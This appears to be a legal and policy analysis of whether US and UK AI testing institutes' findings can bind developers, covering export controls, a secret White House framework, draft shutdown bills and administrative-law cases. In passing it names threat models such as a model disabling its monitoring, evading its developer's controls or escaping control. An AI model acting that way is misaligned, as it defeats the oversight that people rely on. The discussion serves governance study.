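CAISI did the testing this time. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" for a general launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

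That statement is legally correct, but it is hard to believe as a description of what happened. OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back when officials asked, and went ahead after the testing and meetings. But it isn't clear how much the fate of Fable influenced OpenAI's decision to wait. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, to stay on good terms with officials or because it shared some of their worries.

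It is also unclear how much CAISI's results mattered. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions on both GPT-5.6 and the export controls. That is compatible with CAISI having run the tests, because officials could have wanted testing done and then decided on other grounds. No one has published what CAISI found or reported that a bad result would have stopped the launch.

### The framework nobody outside has read

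The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. The White House said the voluntary testing framework was ready but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The order had assigned the writing of the framework to the same three bodies, and no new statute backed them. Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the standards but did not say whether that meant advising, running the tests or helping to decide the results.

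Several senators wrote to ask for details. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework itself, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, as a defendant. The group may suspect that export controls give the voluntary framework its force.

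The lawsuit has revealed very little. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. A few days later the government handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they disclosed almost nothing except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The framework was still secret in mid-October. The National Cyber Director's office has since declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

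The framework's secrecy matters for the legal status of findings because outsiders can't tell how the framework uses them. It might provide that a model above some threshold should stay with trusted partners until CAISI is satisfied with its safeguards. The framework still wouldn't be a statute, but it would give a finding a regular consequence, and companies would plan around it. Or the framework might leave every decision to a meeting of senior officials.

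### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. In an article for the think tank, he argues that several steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone: the administration sets the standards, chooses who gets early access, and decides when a company may release a model to the public. Companies take part because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers and who has access to the framework.

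People with different politics reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued on 26 June that the executive order had established "de facto involuntary licensing". Some press coverage has already dropped the word "voluntary". The article on the lifting of the Anthropic controls said that developers "must" offer new models to the government for up to 30 days of testing, which the order does not require.

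Conner calls the action against Anthropic "a stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to license models. The action did contradict that promise as a matter of policy, but it was legally consistent with the order, which left existing powers alone. This strengthens Conner's argument, because the administration can keep its testing voluntary and still use the export power against a company that disappoints it.

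The description fits the most capable cyber models reasonably well, though the evidence comes from two companies in a single summer. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and some observers saw the order as part of that dispute. If approval depends on how officials feel about the applicant, the system is still a kind of licensing, but it gives other developers little idea of what they have to do.

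Even if Conner is right about all of this, it would follow only that officials can bind AI developers without a new law, not that CAISI's findings bind them. In an ordinary licensing system, the test decides the result. A learner who passes the driving test gets the licence, and the examiner's superiors don't review the decision. In June a legal order restricted two models, with no known CAISI finding behind it. In July CAISI tested a model, and no legal order followed or was needed. So far nobody has produced a case in which CAISI found a model dangerous and an official with legal power restricted it for that reason.

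Defenders could fairly answer that this is too much to ask after one summer, and that advisers often gain real power before anyone can document it. If officials regularly wait for CAISI's results, as they did with GPT-5.6, developers will start to treat a bad result as a prohibition. But nothing obliges officials to continue doing so. According to Transformer, no one in the federal government or at the companies is "legally obliged to listen" to the center's staff.

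When a foreign buyer seeks to acquire a sensitive American company, US law generally requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the threat before the officials who can block the deal decide. The Director has no vote, and those officials may disagree with the analysis, but they can't easily ignore it. CAISI has no such guaranteed role in export control decisions, even though it is part of the Commerce Secretary's department.

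### A finding about AI research

The export power would fit a finding about AI research much less well than it fitted Fable. After Lutnick's letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, suggested in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that a government willing to block hacking models could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. The government might well be willing, but the Export Control Reform Act would give it little help.

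In the worked case, an American company uses an unreleased model to do all the work of its AI researchers. If CAISI reported this to the Commerce Secretary, and the Secretary wanted to act that day, a letter could forbid the company to send the model's weights abroad without a licence, or to let foreign employees handle them. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control, so this letter would have a stronger legal basis than the one about Fable. It could slow a transfer to an overseas data centre, and it might lead the company to guard the weights more carefully.

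It would not stop the research. American staff could keep running the model on American computers without exporting anything. Losing the help of its foreign researchers would give the company one more reason to rely on the model that replaces them.

The Secretary could still ask the company to stop, as the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI gave up only about two weeks of general sales and could expect to launch afterwards. A company asked to stop automating its research would give up its lead for as long as officials stayed worried, and its lawyers would soon point out that the Secretary had no export to forbid.

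## The view that statute should give findings force

In the worked case, officials had no suitable power because Congress wrote the export law for a different problem. Supporters of a new statute want Parliament or Congress to decide in advance who can stop a model, on what evidence, and how its developer can object. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, makes the British argument in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026.

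### What the Commons committee found missing

The committee had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies, and AISI appeared on the last panel of the day.

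The MPs praised AISI's work but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company safety assessments differ. Today, the company's view prevails in such a disagreement because the company controls the model.

Five of the ten gaps the MPs listed affect what a finding can do. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, so AISI can measure a model's abilities but has no legal threshold to compare them with. The government has no statutory power to get access to a model. No independent body has to check companies' safety claims. Controls on how companies train, contain and use models before release are too weak. If AISI found that a model was dangerous, ministers would lack the power to halt its deployment.

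The weak controls before release matter most for AI research automation, because the model in the worked case never leaves the company. The committee writes of "internal pre-release deployment", so it evidently counts a company's own use of a model as deployment. A bill would need to say so explicitly, because a power to halt deployment would not cover the worked case if "deployment" meant only supply to customers.

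The committee's reasoning supports having a regulator separate from AISI. The committee holds that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers informing them. It also attributes AISI's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. If AISI had to enforce its findings, companies might become less candid, and scientists who joined to study models might leave if their job became defending orders in court.

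The committee accepts that American and Chinese firms, which are beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the advanced models. It is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

Other parliamentarians had been pressing ministers since the summer. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in and asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain.

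Ministers have two months to answer such reports (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), so a reply to Byrne's committee is due in mid-January. None seems to have appeared by early December. One reason for caution is economic. In the Lords debate of 4 June, a peer said that the UK "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe, where regulation has damaged innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Byrne's committee replies that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Those estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

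### Who should decide

None of the main proposals in either country directly gives AISI or CAISI the power to halt a model. Letting an institute make that decision itself would be quick, and would stop politicians from overruling the testers to please a company. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act went as far as letting CAISI's director license private auditors, according to DLA Piper. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead.

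A separate regulator could take the institute's finding and decide what the company must do about it. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for an American one and suggests it have five members. He sees a good argument for making them independent of the President, to reduce political pressure, but doubts that Congress can still do this, because the Supreme Court has recently ruled out most independent agencies. A President could promise not to dismiss the members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

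Any law that gives findings force has to settle how much weight the regulator must give them. Requiring the regulator to accept a finding would in effect let the institute decide, and letting the regulator ignore it would make the finding only advice. A law could instead require the regulator either to act on the finding or to publish its reasons for not acting, which a court could then examine. The UK and the US already have expert bodies whose advice carries this kind of weight.

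The remaining candidates are a minister and a court, and four draft texts show how each would work. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Britain. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, proposed a shutdown power in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the United States, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October. Critics judged it worse than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

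| Draft | Who decides | Trigger | How a developer could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's bill | Home Secretary | Reasonable belief in a likely breach and "a material risk of contributing to the development of an ASI system" | Ordinary judicial review; the bill provides no appeal |
| Sobel's amendment | A Secretary of State | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that AI has helped compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | High Court, which can cancel measures and order compensation |
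| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Fast administrative hearing, then federal court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | A foreseeable, "imminent enumerated risk" | Oppose the Commerce Department's petition in court |

### ControlAI's ban on automated research

ControlAI's bill would forbid automated AI research outright. Its main target is artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage Britain's security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as an "accelerant" of superintelligence. Anyone who intentionally worked on it could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

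Under the bill, research is "automated" if an AI system shapes its aims, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A finding that a model *can* do all of a company's research would therefore not prove the offence on its own, because prosecutors would also have to show that the company was trying to let the model work without this human approval.

The company could respond by having a researcher approve each stage, perhaps without reading much of it. The bill's rules on hacking and other dangerous abilities disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such exclusion, even though a company would have most reason to use token approval there.

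AISI's finding would be more useful for a suspension notice, because the Home Secretary would only need to reasonably believe that a breach was likely and that continuing the work could contribute to superintelligence. The notice could stop the research for whatever period it specified. Inspectors could also compel a company to let them test a model, and could forbid the company from watching the test or keeping the detailed results.

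The bill has a separate emergency power for cases where nobody has broken the law. A direction under it could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. But the power depends on a model's skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Research automation is not on that list, though the Home Secretary could add it with Parliament's approval.

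The bill does not name AISI, but it would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to "a public authority". This might give AISI a way to acquire powers without another Act, though the Home Secretary would remain responsible for their use.

A company that disobeyed a notice could defend itself at trial by showing a "reasonable excuse", but it would have to risk a conviction to do so. The offences also apply only if a substantial part of the activity takes place in Britain, so the company in the worked case could carry on in California.

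### Sobel's shutdown power

Sobel's amendment covers emergencies that have already begun. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had contributed, and that the result could be large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to life. Logs from the affected network would be much better evidence of this than a capability test, though AISI might help work out what the AI had done.

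The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which rules out an unreleased model. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI "on UK soil". Under Sobel's wording, it would help only if the AI were already available in one of these ways and had already helped to compromise a network.

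The amendment would let ministers create the shutdown power by regulation, rather than creating it directly. The regulations would have to make data centres install the necessary equipment and rehearse emergencies. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would report to Parliament within seven days. The right to go to the High Court applies when officials enforce the rules, for example by closing a building. It belongs to "the operator or provider", which may not include a developer that only rents the computers.

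Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The government had not endorsed it, and the Commons had not considered it by 3 June.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", according to the bill text that Trahan's office published. That power would therefore cover the unreleased model in the worked case. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

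The evidence is harder to supply. As in the June draft, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but the Secretary would also have to find that the risk was present or impending. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, acting without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping control. CAISI could probably provide much of the evidence against a model that was exceptionally good at designing cyber weapons. A finding that a model could do all of a company's research would still not be enough. CAISI would also need evidence about control, such as tests in which the model disabled its monitoring.

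The Secretary does not have to wait for CAISI or agree with it. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but can overrule them. CAISI's best route to influence is a requirement about methods. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, staff must apply them to the developer's case, and the Secretary must attach the results to the written finding. CAISI is in the same department and develops such methods, so its tests could become the required ones. But the Secretary could avoid this duty by publishing no methods.

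Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains in its summary of the bill how an order would develop:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order needs the full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
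3. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court.

This is far more than Anthropic got from Lutnick in June. But a Secretary could repeat the 18-day restriction on Fable under a provisional order and lift it before the full written finding was due. The order would still have to state its preliminary basis and the conditions for ending it.

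The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent the Secretary from using an export letter for the same purpose, though a Secretary might cite a different reason, such as espionage.

Private testers would have a more formal role than CAISI. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decide to do nothing.

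The bill has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Anthropic's draft and the case for a court

Anthropic's bill starts in a similar way. Independent evaluators would examine a developer and its models and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match the FRONTIER Act's, and the listed causes are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls.

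The department itself could not then stop the model. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. CAISI is part of the department, so its finding would presumably be one more piece of evidence for the developer's experts to attack.

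The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge might well consider it anyway, but the omission gives the developer's lawyers a useful argument.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the role of the courts in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", and compared the procedure to how American officials handle urgent workplace dangers. He added that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. After Lutnick's letter, Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about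 abuse.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answers that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. He notes that this already happened with Fable, "in a terrible ad hoc fashion", and would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that by letting the government act at once but requiring it to justify itself afterwards. This protects the developer without making the government wait for a judge.

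Anthropic's draft might leave the government with less power than it has now. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says the draft does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both could be right if the bar applies only to suspensions for the listed risks, but a court might have to decide. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

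Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with addressing automated AI research and failures to contain a model, and considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on both. But automated research is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model. A finding like the one in the worked case might lead to other duties under the draft, but the company could still keep using the model.

Cimino called the draft's language on state laws "not precise enough", and Anthropic has promised to rewrite it. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California law.

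### Keeping companies' cooperation

Opponents fear that an institute issuing binding findings would lose the trust of scientists and companies. One answer is to leave enforcement to a separate regulator, which would help protect the voluntary cooperation that Byrne's committee values in AISI. The FRONTIER Act goes further by leaving compulsory testing to private verifiers. A very large developer would have to give its verifier access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on that access. CAISI could continue testing by agreement.

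The difficulty is that the developer would choose its own verifier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft, who can certify themselves, would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by requiring verifiers to hold a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke that licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, which would make it safer for them to report bad news. These are good incentives, but revoking a licence after a catastrophe would do little for the victims, and a lenient verifier could attract many customers before then.

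ControlAI's bill would also require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for companies that had taken prescribed precautions, so that fear of prosecution would not deter them from reporting an accidental result. The scheme would help a company that was surprised by what its model could do, but it would be of little use to one that had deliberately automated its research, because reporting would mean confessing to a crime that carries a life sentence.

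### Keeping thresholds up to date

A threshold that Parliament or Congress writes into law this year may cover the wrong danger next year. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by leaving detailed technical standards out of the law and having licensed verifiers judge each developer's safeguards. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science develops. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence when new technology makes its methods obsolete.

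The bill's coverage rules are less flexible. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says tying coverage to investment spares smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a developer might build an equally dangerous model with too little computing power for the bill to apply, and only Congress could extend the bill to cover it.

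Anthropic's draft is even more rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and states would lose much of their power to fill the gap. Sobel's amendment has no capability threshold to update, but it would apply only after AI has helped to compromise a network.

The FRONTIER Act stays flexible largely because its central standard is broad. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That standard will not go out of date, but it requires a private company to weigh new medicines and economic growth against the chance of many deaths. Byrne's committee wants to leave that kind of decision to an elected government.

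## What effect a finding has under present US law

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so a CAISI finding has only the effect that existing law gives it. That law doesn't let CAISI order anyone to do anything, but it determines whether a developer can ask a court to set a finding aside and whether others can use the finding against the developer.

### What Congress lets NIST do

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. CAISI has no statute of its own, so it can do only what Congress allows NIST to do. NIST's founding act, which Congress passed in 1901 and has amended many times since, authorises the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to keep the national standards of measurement, develop test methods, help industry improve its products and advise the President on standards policy. It gives NIST no general power to issue orders to private companies.

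The best legal basis for CAISI's testing is a section that Congress added in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The section directs NIST to develop standards, guidelines and test methods for AI and to write a "voluntary" framework for managing its risks. NIST may test a model that a developer provides, but the section does not require developers to provide models or to act on the results.

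Obernolte's proposed ban on using companies' information to regulate has a precedent in the law governing NIST. In 2014 Congress barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company using information that NIST had received for its voluntary work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. That ban doesn't cover tests of whether a model can do AI research, so a regulator who learned of a finding from such a test today could use it, provided the regulator had a suitable legal power and no confidentiality agreement prevented it.

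Some of NIST's technical work is compulsory, but only for the government. NIST drafts security standards for the computers of civilian federal agencies. The Commerce Secretary issues them under a separate statute, which makes the minimum security requirements "compulsory and binding", and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 holds the head of each agency responsible for complying. The President can reject or change a standard. NIST draws on much the same expertise when it gives companies voluntary advice, but Congress requires agencies to comply with these standards.

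NIST's validation of encryption products is the closest it comes to a binding finding about a private company's work. An accredited laboratory tests the product against NIST's standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner decide whether to validate it. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use validated products. A vendor whose product fails can still sell it to everyone else, so the finding binds the agencies rather than the vendor. The government could adopt a similar rule for the AI models it buys, and a developer with large federal contracts would then take CAISI's tests very seriously. The rule would have little effect on a model that its developer never intends to sell.

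### The test for final agency action

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong may want a judge to set it aside, but the Administrative Procedure Act normally allows this only for "final agency action". The Supreme Court stated the modern test for final agency action in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997).

The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that a federal irrigation scheme, the Klamath Project, threatened two endangered species of sucker. It gave the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the scheme, steps to avoid this, including keeping reservoirs above certain levels. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they wanted the water. The government argued that the Service's written opinion wasn't final, because the Bureau didn't legally have to follow it.

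The Court set two conditions. First, the agency must have reached its final decision, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. Second, the action must determine someone's rights or obligations, or be one from which "legal consequences will flow".

Nobody disputed the first condition. The Service's opinion met the second because it changed the Bureau's legal position. The Bureau could lawfully harm some of the fish if it kept to the stated conditions, but its staff risked civil and criminal penalties if it departed from them. The Bureau could still disagree, but it would have to give reasons on a subject where the Service was the expert, and it would bear the risk of being wrong. Congress could give CAISI's findings a similar legal effect without letting the center make the final decision.

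A CAISI evaluation could easily meet the first condition. When CAISI sends a developer its settled conclusion, it has finished its work, whereas a tester's first impressions in an email are tentative. The second condition is the obstacle, because no federal statute makes a developer's conduct lawful or unlawful based on what CAISI concludes.

### Second-hand smoke and dioxin

Two cases about cancer findings, which different appeals courts decided about a year apart, show how much a finding's legal consequences matter. In January 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina threw out most of the report because the EPA had left the tobacco industry off an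 advisory committee that by law had to include industry representatives.

The Fourth Circuit overturned the companies' victory in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). The judges called the industry's exclusion "unexplained" but held that they had no power to review the report. Congress had authorised the EPA to research indoor air and publish the results, but expressly ruled out "any regulatory program". The report therefore created no legal duties, however much it damaged the companies.

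The General Services Administration (GSA) relied partly on the EPA's report when it banned smoking in federal vehicles. The Fourth Circuit treated the ban as the GSA's own decision, because the GSA was free to ignore the EPA. The judges also feared that a contrary ruling would let people sue over almost any government publication they disliked.

The tobacco companies argued that the report was "de facto regulation". The court replied that recognising a kind of regulation that no statute authorised would upset the system Congress had set up. A court would probably give much the same answer to a developer who complained that CAISI's tests had become a de facto licence. Adam Conner may well be right about how the administration treats new models, but a court would judge a test report by what it legally required.

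Unlike the EPA's research statute, NIST's AI provisions contain no express ban on regulation, so a court would have to reason from the absence of any regulatory power. It would probably reach the same result. Obernolte's bill, which denies the center's director regulatory authority, would make the comparison almost exact.

The other case concerned dioxin, a chemical that some plastics release when they burn. A 1978 amendment requires the health secretary to publish a list of substances known or reasonably expected to cause cancer in people. When the secretary moved dioxin into the "known" category, Brevet Industries sued. Brevet made plastic connectors for open-heart surgery, and more than 95% of its sales depended on hospitals continuing to use PVC, one of the plastics that release dioxin.

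The D.C. Circuit held in *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001) that it could review the health department's carcinogen listing, even though the department said that its list was "for informational purposes only" and that it took no action against the substances on it. Workplace safety rules required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen, and the rules for mines and some state regulations also referred to the list. The court saw further evidence of legal effect in the elaborate procedure the department had to follow to remove a substance.

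Brevet then lost on the merits because the court deferred to the department's reading of its own listing criteria. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019, so a company in Brevet's position might have a somewhat better chance now.

Both agencies had attached the word "carcinogen" to a product, and both labels were bad for sales. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Brevet had suffered enough harm to bring a case, but harm to sales was a separate issue from legal effect. *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*, a case note from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the tobacco companies, records the foundation's argument that such a designation can severely damage a business and ought to be open to review. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but under current law a company can lose a great deal of money because of a government report and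 still have nothing to challenge.

The dioxin listing acquired legal effect through rules that other officials had written. CAISI's findings could acquire it the same way, without any change to CAISI's own powers. If a federal regulator with authority over some use of AI required developers to take precautions whenever CAISI reported a particular ability, the finding would trigger legal duties, and the developer could probably challenge the finding in court. The state regulations in the dioxin case suggest that a state could write such a rule too. No federal rule appears to use CAISI's findings in this way yet.

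CAISI's published model comparisons are closer to the government guide in a 1988 case, which the D.C. Circuit distinguished from Brevet's. An association of manufacturers objected to the guide, which ranked respirators, but the court would not review it because it triggered no duties under other rules. An AI developer whose model did badly in a CAISI comparison would face the same difficulty, even if it quickly lost customers.

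A finding can have legal consequences without imposing a new duty. As SCOTUSblog's *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co., Inc* records, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in 2016 that a landowner could challenge the Army Corps of Engineers' formal determination that a property contained federally protected waters. The determination did not order the owner, a peat-mining business, to do anything, but it denied the owner the five years of protection from government enforcement that a finding of no such waters would have provided.

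The White House's unpublished testing framework could raise this issue. If it formally protects developers from some kind of enforcement when their models fall below a threshold, a court might be able to review a finding that a model is above the threshold. If it offers only better relations with officials, a court could not review the finding. Nor could a court review the NSA Director's decision that a model is a "covered frontier model", because that decision on its face leaves the developer's duties unchanged.

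A developer that cannot challenge a finding directly may still be able to challenge a later decision that relies on it. In the second-hand smoke case, the government's lawyers accepted that the companies might have been able to sue over the smoking ban in federal vehicles. A court could then have asked whether the agency that imposed the ban had good reason to rely on the EPA's science. The same approach would work against an ordinary regulator that relied on a poor CAISI test. It would mostly fail against an export control order, because Congress has exempted such orders from this kind of review.

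### Reports to the President

CAISI's officials have been reporting informally to the White House, and a finding that goes to the President is even harder to challenge. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. After the 1990 census, the Commerce Secretary counted federal employees serving overseas towards the populations of their home states. That method moved a House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State, and Massachusetts sued.

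The Secretary had sent the population figures to the President, who then sent Congress a statement of how many seats each state would get. The Court held that the Secretary's report was not final agency action, because the President did not have to accept it. It also held that Massachusetts could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the President's statement, because the President is not an "agency" under that Act. The Court still considered whether the count violated the Constitution and decided that it did not.

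Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to the closure of a naval shipyard. A commission had recommended a list of bases to close, and the law required the President to accept or reject the whole list. The plaintiffs alleged that the commission and the Defense Secretary had violated the required procedures. As the Fourth Circuit explained in the smoking case, even this limit on the President's choices did not make the recommendation a final decision.

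If CAISI told the President that a model could replace its developer's researchers, the developer would struggle to get a court to review that advice, even if the tests had been careless. It would have a better case against any order that followed. The President needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command a private company, and courts can stop subordinates from carrying out an order that lacks it. In 1952 the Supreme Court did this when President Truman's Commerce Secretary seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies won because Truman lacked that authority, and they did not have to show that he was wrong about the danger of a strike.

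### A panel whose advice became binding

Congress can give an expert body's conclusions legal force if it says so clearly. It did this for the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteers that grades medical services such as cancer screening. The health department created the panel in 1984, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1999, but its recommendations remained advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010. That Act requires most health insurers to cover any service the panel grades A or B, without charging the patient. More than 40 services now have one of those grades.

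Some of CAISI's supporters want the center to follow a similar path. The panel assigns a grade but doesn't fine insurers or order them to do anything. The Affordable Care Act determines what insurers must do based on that grade.

Some businesses that objected to the coverage rules argued that the panel's members held their posts unconstitutionally. The Constitution distinguishes ordinary government employees from "officers", who exercise significant legal authority. The President must nominate the most senior officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. Before 2010 the panel's members were not officers, but they became officers once their grades could bind insurers. The businesses argued that they were senior officers because nobody supervised their work.

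The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). The majority held that the health secretary supervises the panel because the secretary can dismiss members at any time and can review and block a grade before it takes effect. There is time for this review because insurers get at least a year before they have to comply.

The panel's statute says its members should be "independent" and, as far as practicable, not subject to political pressure. The businesses argued that this ruled out supervision by a politician. The Supreme Court answered that any independence the clause gave the panel from the secretary would cover how members form their recommendations, and would not stop the secretary from deciding whether those recommendations take effect.

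CAISI would need a similar arrangement to issue binding findings. Its scientists could test a model and draft the finding, but a properly appointed officer would have to issue it. If Congress wanted CAISI's director to do this as an inferior officer, the President or the Commerce Secretary would have to appoint the director, because NIST's director is not the head of a department. The Secretary would also need real control, such as the power to reverse a finding. The Secretary would not have to review every finding, since the Supreme Court requires only the discretion to do so.

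This limits how independent such findings could be. A member of the President's cabinet, possibly one eager for a model to succeed, could block a finding that the model was dangerous. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used the power to dismiss advisers less than three weeks before the ruling, when he removed all 17 members of another panel, which advises on vaccines.

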